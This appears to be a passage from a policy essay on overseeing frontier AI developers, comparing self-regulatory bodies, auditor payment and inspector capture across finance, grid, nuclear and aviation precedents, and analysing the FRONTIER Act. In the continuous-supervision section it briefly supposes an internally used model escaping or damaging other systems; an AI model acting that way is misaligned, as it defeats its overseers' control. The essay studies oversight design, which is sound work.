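The company papers give few details on how an SRO would choose its board or punish a member. Mark Thomas, who had proposed an AI SRO in April, filled in many of these details at the end of July. His SRO would at first cover any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations), a level that only a handful of models reach. The supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members would have an incentive to set it in their own favour. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them.

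Member companies would elect the industry governors. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

Suppose the board had seven independent governors and five from industry. If the five voted together, they would need only two of the seven to win. FINRA's board, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry, has the same two-seat margin. The appointment rule would help the industry further, because three of its five governors could keep out any candidate they considered too strict. Thomas reasonably wants independent governors whom companies respect, but after a decade of such vetoes the board might contain nobody the companies feared.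 Nguyen and colleagues report a related worry about FINRA, "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest among the public members can gradually shift the board's attention away from the public's priorities.

The supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and budget and hear appeals. Thomas expects that members, if left alone, would write only enough rules to satisfy the statute. The supervisor could therefore require the SRO to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. It could also punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules. A levy on companies that provide computing power would pay for everything, within limits set by statute.

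Thomas also expects developers to support enforcement against their rivals, since each rule burdens some of them more than others. They may, but six companies that could all accuse one another might just as easily agree to keep quiet, especially if each has incidents of its own to explain.

### Whether a private board escapes the president

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of almost any agency that might supervise an AI SRO. Thomas argues that he could not dismiss the SRO's board members, because they would not be government officials. This is the plan's main attraction for anyone who fears political interference.

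A court could treat the board as part of the government for constitutional purposes even if a statute calls it private. The Supreme Court did so with Amtrak in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), because the government had created Amtrak by a special law to serve public goals and had kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Thomas's board would mostly choose its own members, which makes it less likely to be treated as governmental, although Congress or a selection committee would have to pick the first independent governors.

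Private status also creates a legal difficulty, because Congress may not let private groups regulate others without government control. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission made the decisions.

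Courts still apply this distinction. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the horse-racing SRO because the Federal Trade Commission could not change its rules, and Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI SRO that ordered a developer to withdraw a model might face the same objection, so the statute should give the supervisor a fast way to confirm such orders.

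The law therefore limits how independent the board can be. Under Thomas's plan, a president could not dismiss a governor for failing a model from a company the president favored. But the president's appointee could reject the rule behind the test, refuse the budget or overturn the result on appeal. Thomas would prefer to build the supervisor from the Commerce Department's testing center, whose staff already report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Thomas would require the supervisor to explain new rules and rule changes, and would let courts review disputes. Those safeguards may protect the SRO more than the board's private status does.

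In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis concludes that the supervisor should have much less power and recommends the model of international accounting standards. The accounting profession wrote these standards through its own organisation from 1973 until 2001, when the SEC's refusal to recognise them forced a change. Members of the new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else.

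Politicians have nevertheless put pressure on accounting boards whose members they could not dismiss. In 1993 the American board, which Gadinis considers to have the same design, proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Technology companies campaigned against the proposal, the Senate condemned it by 88 votes to 9, and the board backed down. It adopted the rule in 2004, after several large accounting scandals.

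### Separating standards from tests

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer, but they would not let one industry-funded organisation do everything. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the defence research group RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil liberties, would run the evaluations.

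They would also have developers pair several years of funding with access to their models, including those used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. They doubt that regulators in Brussels or Tokyo would otherwise trust the verdicts of a body funded by American companies.

This separation would protect against capture better than adding two or three public seats, because the companies would have no financial influence over the standards. Congress is the obvious source of outside funding, though it has so far given the Commerce Department's testing center very little.

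### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding them kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its dealers and had let them influence it too much. It made the association spend $100 million on better enforcement and fill at least half the seats on its board from outside the industry.

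Two academics were able to discover this pattern because share prices are public. An AI SRO's test results would mostly be confidential, so a similar understanding among developers could last much longer.

FINRA, formed in 2007, has a public majority on its board, but many brokers with poor records still work in the industry. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's database to follow all registered financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. Roughly half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found new work in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit misconduct as the average adviser.

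The study does not show that a government agency would have been stricter, because no government agency oversees a comparable group of advisers. FINRA also deserves some credit for publishing the records that made the study possible.

Those records are incomplete because brokers can ask arbitrators to delete customers' complaints. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) examined several thousand requests and found that arbitrators granted most of them, although FINRA describes deletion as an extraordinary remedy. The study also found that brokers who had cleared their records were more than three times as likely as the average broker to face new misconduct findings. The customer had often settled already and had no reason to oppose the request, so arbitrators often heard only the broker's side. Since 2023, many requests have gone to panels of three specially trained arbitrators, who must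 all agree to a deletion.

Frontier developers would have the same motive to remove incidents from a register, but a statute could forbid removals. A developer that disputed an incident could add its own account to the record.

### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the electricity grid. The industry founded it in 1968, after a blackout in the Northeast, and for almost four decades companies could ignore its standards without penalty. In August 2003 overgrown trees and a broken alarm system in Ohio led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the voluntary standards. Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and the first mandatory ones took effect in 2007.

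NERC has remained slow to set standards even though they are now compulsory. Industry representatives still draft the standards and vote on them. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. After a cold spell caused power cuts in Texas in 2011, investigators recommended better preparation for winter, and the industry adopted voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut off power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses, and at least 246 people died. FERC approved the first compulsory cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the 2011 power cuts.

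NERC moved much faster when FERC set a deadline. Gunmen damaged a California substation in 2013, and the following March FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline. This supports Thomas's plan to let the supervisor demand rules by a fixed date. But even 90 days is a long time in an industry that may release several models in that period.

### Peer pressure at nuclear plants

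The strongest case for self-regulation comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of engineers, some on loan from other plants, to inspect every nuclear plant and rate it from 1 to 5. It does not publish the ratings but discusses them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

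The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also tightened its rules after the accident, so the improvement was not all due to INPO, but people who study the industry generally think INPO helped.

Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that utilities cooperated because their executives believed another serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. Several other conditions helped. Most utilities had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they had learned. The industry's mutual insurer required membership in INPO and took its ratings into account, and the NRC could shut a plant if persuasion failed.

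That last condition mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a blunt letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Frontier developers share some of this common fate, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But they compete directly for customers, so a developer that delays a model for safety may lose business to a rival, and one that explains a new safeguard in detail may reveal how its model works. No mutual insurer can threaten to drop a careless developer, and no federal agency has the NRC's clear legal power to shut one down. Without those conditions, private ratings would probably have less effect on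 AI companies than they had on utilities.

### Credit ratings after issuers began to pay

Nguyen and colleagues consider credit ratings the closest comparison for evaluators paid by developers. American rating agencies charged investors for ratings until about 1970. They then began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

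The agencies began charging corporate issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, which let researchers compare them. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) looked at bonds that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose mainly for bonds where it could expect larger fees or the issuer had weaker credit, which is where one would expect a conflict of interest to matter most.

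The worst failures came in mortgage securities, where a few large issuers brought the agencies a lot of repeat business. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Mistaken forecasts of house prices explain part of this. The frontier AI market is similar in that it has a few large developers with a lot of business to offer auditors.

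Competition among credit rating agencies did not solve the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. This is a difficulty for *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which proposes that government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Ball hopes that competition will show which methods of oversight work best, and the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But developers would choose their own certifiers, and might care more about leniency than quality.

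Shopping for a lenient assessor can work even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors use slightly different tests, and each independently has a 30% chance of passing a borderline model. A developer that can approach all five and show the regulator only the best result has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of having a pass to show. A law could reduce this risk by making developers report every assessor they approach.

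### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and randomly chose the others for a new one, which had several parts:

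- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also sent engineers to measure pollution at factories in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as if auditors had chosen a number that would pass.

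Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked with both groups of factories during the same period and reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied. The old incentives must therefore explain much of the false reporting, rather than a shortage of skill or honest people. Factories with the new audits cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

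The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. However, the extra pay for accuracy in the second year seemed to improve reports further. The regulator could close the worst-offending factories or cut off their water and electricity, which gave factories a reason to clean up that a developer may lack.

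### Assigning auditors to developers

Some bills before Congress would use independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed private bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. If developers choose and pay them, IVOs will work on similar terms to auditors under Gujarat's old system. The auditors that the accord's six signatories have promised to hire by the end of December will also work on similar terms.

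Congress could instead have developers pay into a central fund, which the regulator would use to pay the IVOs it assigns. The regulator would also repeat some of the tests. An example with invented figures shows how these measures work together. Suppose an IVO expects $10 million in future profit from a developer, and has a 50% chance of losing that business if it fails the developer's model. Passing the model dishonestly is then worth $5 million to the IVO on average. If the regulator would revoke the IVO's licence, worth $40 million, on discovering the false pass, dishonesty is profitable on average only when the chance of discovery is below 12.5%.

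In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney's emissions and usually tell whether the first reading was wrong. AI tests are less exact. If the regulator repeated 20% of them and a repeat exposed a false pass only half the time, a false pass would have a 10% chance of being discovered, too low to deter the IVO. The regulator could repeat more tests, but assigning IVOs to developers would help more. An IVO's verdict could then neither win nor lose it a developer's business, so it would not risk losing $5 million by failing a developer.

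Random assignment is harder with six developers than with 473 factories. There may be only three or four competent IVOs, and each would soon have worked for every developer. They might also hope to sell the developers other services, such as security advice or test software, which would bring back the conflict of interest. The licence should therefore bar an IVO from doing any other business with frontier developers.

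## Keeping inspectors independent of the companies they watch

A government inspector can come to see a developer's problems as the developer does, even if the inspector takes no pay from the company and doesn't want to work there. An inspector who watches one developer for three years depends on its engineers to explain its records, point out which test results matter and answer questions promptly. Those engineers are usually clever, well informed and friendly, and an inspector who keeps pressing them will have a slower and lonelier job than one who accepts a plausible explanation.

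The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that regulators tend to side with people who seem like themselves, people of high status, and people they know. All three tendencies are likely in frontier AI, because inspectors may have studied with developers' safety staff and a job at a leading developer carries more prestige than one in government.

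When an inspector drops an objection after a month with a company's engineers, outsiders can't easily tell whether the inspector gave in or had been wrong at the start. One way to find out is to see whether a new inspector reaches the same judgement. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 private audits of factories that supply large companies, and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. The factories may have fixed the faults their auditors pointed out, but then a new auditor should have found fewer faults too.

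### Continuous supervision

Familiarity is a bigger danger if the regulator watches developers all year. Wills recommends this kind of supervision in work for GovAI, a research organisation. Supervisors can read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff without first suspecting an offence. They also have wide discretion to act, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a licence. A statute would forbid companies to train models using more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another.

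Checks at release come too late for some dangers. A developer may use a new model internally for months before selling it, and the model could escape or damage other systems during that time. Supervisors could learn about such a model before the public does. They would also know the company well enough to notice when a report left something out, and they could ask questions that the developer did not expect and could not easily prepare for.

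Wills concedes that supervisors can become too deferential to companies, especially when those companies pay far more than government, and that wide discretion can produce arbitrary decisions. Wills's article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify these risks, conditions Wills thinks frontier AI meets.

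### Two sets of examiners at the same bank

American banking is an unusually good test of whether two supervisors judge the same company alike. A state-chartered bank answers to both a state agency and a federal one. Under a 1994 law, the two could take turns examining it, normally every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The timetable did not depend on the bank's health, so the bank should have been in no worse condition when one agency examined it than when the other did.

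*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare ratings from 1996 to 2010. Both agencies applied the same rules and rated banks from 1 (best) to 5. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that left a bank with a 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly offsetting the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most discretion. Judging whether an AI developer takes safety seriously would require similar discretion.

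States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and banks with a large gap between their federal and state ratings were more likely to have trouble later. This suggests that the stricter federal examiners were usually more accurate, though strict examiners are not always right. State regulators objected that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve System, one of the agencies in the comparison.

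State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy. Agencies short of money and skilled staff were also more lenient. The 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the gap to capture by industry, but the final version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Officials can evidently go easy on a company out of honest concern for the people who depend on it. An AI regulator's staff might feel the same concern about a developer whose troubles could bring down the stock market.

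### Deference at the New York Fed

Federal examiners were stricter than state ones but may still have been too lenient. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest Wall Street banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to review how it had supervised them before the financial crisis. Staff told Beim that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference", which made them less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

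Staff gave these opinions after a disaster, and Beim had no second set of ratings to check them against. Still, staff seldom gain much by telling an investigator that their agency was too soft. The New York Fed's examiners already had a legal right to see the banks' records, so access alone does not prevent deference.

Beim recommended hiring outspoken examiners and assessing staff on their willingness to contradict their managers. This is difficult. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and said managers had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

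### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. The NRC says it had about 150 of them in 2022, with at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, watch repairs and ask workers about safety concerns. Most live nearby, so the NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff.

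The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires each resident inspector to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers must watch each inspector at work once a year where practicable, and record in the annual review how objective the inspector is. The manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the company.

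The main safeguard is a limit on how long an inspector may stay at one plant. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) is the source for the limit's history up to 1997. In 1983 Congress's auditors found that inspectors typically took one to two years to get to know a plant. The last column of the table assumes this takes 18 months.

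| Maximum stay | When it applied | Share of the stay left after learning the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Until 1981 | 50% |
| 5 years | 1981–84 and 1988–98 | 70% |
| 7 years | From 1998, at first as a trial | 79% |
| 10 years | Approved in 2025 | 85% |

The NRC seems to have made most of these changes because of cost and recruitment, more than evidence about objectivity. The auditors opposed compulsory moves because such moves drove out experienced people, and the NRC set no fixed limit from 1984 to 1988. In fiscal year 1997, 39 resident inspectors left the programme, about 22% of the total and twice as many as three years earlier. The seven-year limit began as a budget cut that would save $1.75 million. Callan thought the five-year limit had helped to keep inspectors objective but offered no measurements.

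*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commission chose ten years because it still struggled to fill the posts. Hanson supported the change because the old rule forced inspectors to move house at least every seven years (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). By the table's figures, the extra three years raise the share of fully informed inspection by only six percentage points, so the change makes more sense as a way to recruit inspectors than as a way to gain expertise.

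The NRC rated its annual measure of "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" red, the worst grade, for 2025. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, attributes the result to the government shutdown. The measure presumably counts inspectors' visits to other plants, because a shutdown could reduce those but would be unlikely to make inspectors more biased. An AI regulator that tracked only such visits would not know whether its inspectors' judgements had changed.

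In March 2026 the NRC also adopted a new inspection programme. Together with earlier and proposed changes, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Regional offices will send fewer and smaller teams, and the commission will rely more on resident inspectors. The reactors' good record may justify fewer hours. But resident inspectors may now stay longer at one plant, and fewer visiting inspectors will be there to notice if a resident inspector has grown lenient.

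### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check aircraft designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough specialists. It used to appoint these people individually, and they reported to it directly. A rule adopted in 2005 let the FAA authorise a whole company instead, and Boeing's managers then chose who did the work. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

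One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know this. Some Boeing employees did work on the FAA's behalf. Among those who answered a 2016 Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later obtained, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

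Delegation was not the only cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. But a regulator that has delegated most of the technical work has fewer people who can spot a misleading answer.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee in this role and banned managers from interfering with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder but not impossible, for example through decisions about pay. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. This will let the FAA see whether the two groups find the same faults.

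Congress would repeat the earlier Boeing arrangement if it let a developer's own safety team certify the developer's models. If the regulator needs developers' employees to run some of the tests, it should at least choose those employees itself, talk to them without their managers present and repeat part of their work.

### Access to AI models

There is little direct evidence about AI companies' influence on officials. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said companies gained influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven thought officials deferred to companies because of the companies' status. These are informed opinions about where to look for capture, but they would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

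Control over information matters especially because government testers have relied on access that developers choose to grant. At a British summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that Britain's AI Safety Institute still could not test most leading models before release.

A developer can gain leverage from its control over access without threatening anyone. Suppose a government team expects to test eight more of a developer's models and to find a serious flaw in two of them. It has just found a moderate flaw in the current model, and thinks a blunt public report would raise the chance of losing access by 30 percentage points. Publishing that report would reduce the number of serious flaws the team expects to find by 0.6 (30% of two). A tester who cared only about public safety might soften the report if the current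 flaw seemed less important than that expected loss. The same reasoning would apply to the next moderate flaw, so the developer might never receive a blunt report.

If the developer had no legal way to end the tests, the team would have no such reason to hold back. A federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires nuclear plant owners to give resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. An AI statute could likewise give inspectors the same access as the developer's own safety team, including to models the company uses only internally and to versions without safeguards.

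The Constitution limits surprise inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant if an owner refused to let them in. When this case was cited against its resident inspectors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that licence holders had consented to inspection in advance. Congress could make this consent a condition of selling frontier models in the United States. If it prefers not to license developers, it should create a fast procedure for obtaining warrants.

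Even if inspectors had a legal right of access, a developer could still answer slowly, send its least helpful engineer or hand over more documents than they could read, so the statute needs deadlines and fines. Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft, so inspectors should examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, even though this means spending more time among its staff.

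### Checks inside the regulator

A regulator loses expertise when it rotates inspectors, but it can reduce the loss by moving them one at a time. For example, if four inspectors watch each developer for two years each, one of them changes every six months, and a newcomer needs six months to learn the company, then three of the four will always know it well. The newcomer can also question habits that the others have stopped noticing. Inspectors need not move house when they switch between AI developers, since they can do much of the work from a central office. This avoids the hardship that made nuclear posts hard to fill.

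A second team could examine one subject, such as protection against theft, at all six developers in the same month. If one company says a safeguard is impossible, the team may have seen it working at another. Repeating a fifth of all tests would take about three of every 20 engineers away from new work, and developers would have to host more visits.

The regulator can also separate the people who watch a developer from those who decide whether to act against it. Inspectors would report the facts to a small panel that had no regular dealings with the company. The Federal Reserve made a similar change after the 2008 financial crisis, when it moved some authority over the largest banks from New York to a committee in Washington. A company would find it harder to win over a distant panel, but the panel would take longer to decide and may misunderstand the technology. Inspectors would need the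 power to impose a short emergency restriction while they waited for its decision.

Formal dissent procedures let inspectors object in writing when a manager weakens a finding. The NRC has such procedures, but they take time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, recommended improvements after a workshop with former commissioners and staff. In March 2026 the commission revised its dissent programme to shorten each case, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

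At least one employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objected, while the agency was preparing this year's cuts to inspections, to its new method of deciding which problems count as more than minor. The NRC sent the commissioners the objection and its reply in a non-public document, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. An AI regulator could give dissenters five working days to write their case, let urgent decisions take effect in the meantime, and publish the dissent after removing any dangerous details.

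### Checks from outside

Publishing inspection reports lets outsiders compare inspectors' judgements with later events. The NRC publishes most of its reports after checking them for trade secrets, whereas bank ratings are confidential. Agarwal and colleagues could compare state and federal examiners only because they had access to confidential data. For AI, experts would have to spend time removing details that could help attackers. The regulator could publish its verdict at once and the technical details after the developer had fixed the fault.

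An inspector general, who reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head, can find problems that managers would prefer to ignore. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the commission let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had corroded almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, a conclusion the NRC's chairman disputed.

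*Audit of the NRC's Drop-In Meeting Policies and Procedures* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2022) found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had little guidance on informal private meetings with outsiders, including companies. The office has also investigated inconsistent guidance on resident inspectors' assignments and objectivity (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Such investigations usually come too late to change the original decision, and they take up staff time. An inspector general for AI would also need technical staff, because auditors must understand a test to judge whether an inspector was too generous.

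A public advocate would argue against the company before the regulator decides. Many US states pay an office to represent households when electricity companies ask for higher prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators were less generous to utilities where such an office existed. An advocate could also work in AI cases that involve secret information. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance normally hears only from the government, but since 2015 it has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances to argue the other side.

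Ten advocates and technical advisers at $400,000 each, including equipment, would cost $4 million a year. The regulator would also face more competition for scarce experts, and disputed decisions might take weeks longer. Congress could limit the advocates and advisers to new rules, appeals and decisions to release a model that had failed a test, and keep them out of emergency orders.

If states have parallel powers, they can step in when federal inspectors become lenient, but a state may also go easy on its own companies. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, which depends on income tax from their employees. State bank examiners have been more lenient when unemployment was high, and Californian officials might react similarly if a strict order threatened local jobs. New York has less reason to protect those developers, although its economy depends heavily on the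 stock market.

Developers would have to answer some questions twice, and federal and state regulators might give them conflicting orders. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also warns that parallel bank supervision has delayed responses to new risks and let banks exploit differences between the rules. Congress could reduce duplication by having federal and state inspectors share evidence, but should be wary of letting one skip an examination because the other has done it. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient when banking agencies switched from examining banks in the same period to taking turns.

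## Comparing the American bills provision by provision

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most developed of the bills before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill would put oversight of frontier developers in the Commerce Department, give most of the work to one new official, and have the largest companies assessed by licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

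In a press release that Capitol Releases reposted, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws. Many of them are in the clauses on the regulator.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

A developer's duties increase with its size. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of a serious safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.

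Only a "very large" developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, must retain an IVO. A company with $30 billion in spending but only $4 billion in revenue would not need one, however dangerous its models were.

The new official may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model using 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing power, the model would fall outside the law until Congress amended the law. Companies just above a threshold could lobby the official to raise it, but anyone who wanted it lowered would have to persuade Congress.

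### An office created in a definition

The bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one sentence of its definitions, which lets the Commerce secretary choose who fills it. No other clause sets up an office, authorises money for it or lets it pay staff more than the General Schedule allows. The under secretary may charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of keeping a register of them.

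Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary must issue three sets of rules, covering the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the kinds of change to a model or framework that trigger new duties. The under secretary must also open confidential channels for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks by the same deadline. Each set of rules has to go through public notice and comment, which often takes an established agency a year or more, and this agency would first have to hire its staff.

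The paperwork that follows would be easier to manage. A very large developer would have to submit at least ten scheduled filings a year: four summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, two IVO reports, two follow-up reports, an audit and a registration. Six such developers would submit at least sixty, which a handful of officials could read but not check for accuracy.

Seven weeks before introducing the bill, its sponsors circulated a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Critics who compared the two texts found that the draft gave most of these duties to the director of Commerce's existing testing center, CAISI. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The July bill dropped the funding and the pay clause and does not mention CAISI.

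Even if a bill authorises money, the appropriations committees must still vote the funds. Commerce could also lend the under secretary some of CAISI's testers, but moving them to writing rules would leave fewer people to test models.

### Is the appointment constitutional?

Under the Constitution, the president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers alone. The other under secretaries at Commerce all need Senate confirmation. If a court decided that this one was a principal officer, the appointment would be invalid, and a developer or a rejected IVO could challenge the rules and licences the under secretary had issued.

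The answer depends mainly on supervision. The outcome of *Arthrex*, a case about patent judges, depended on whether a Senate-confirmed superior could review their decisions. The FRONTIER Act gives rule-making and licensing directly to the under secretary and does not provide for the secretary to review either.

The bill's defenders can cite a later case, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), in which the Court held that the members of a health task force were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and review their recommendations before these took effect. The Commerce secretary could almost certainly dismiss the under secretary too, since the power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss. The appointment would therefore probably survive. *Braidwood* also weakens a possible argument that a definition cannot create an office, because the justices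 found a power to appoint in a statute that only told an official to "convene" the task force.

A sentence letting the secretary review the under secretary's decisions would remove most of the legal doubt, but it would also encourage companies to take their objections to the secretary, whose department promotes American business. Requiring Senate confirmation would settle the legal question without that drawback, though the post might stay empty for longer.

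### How the bill would license IVOs

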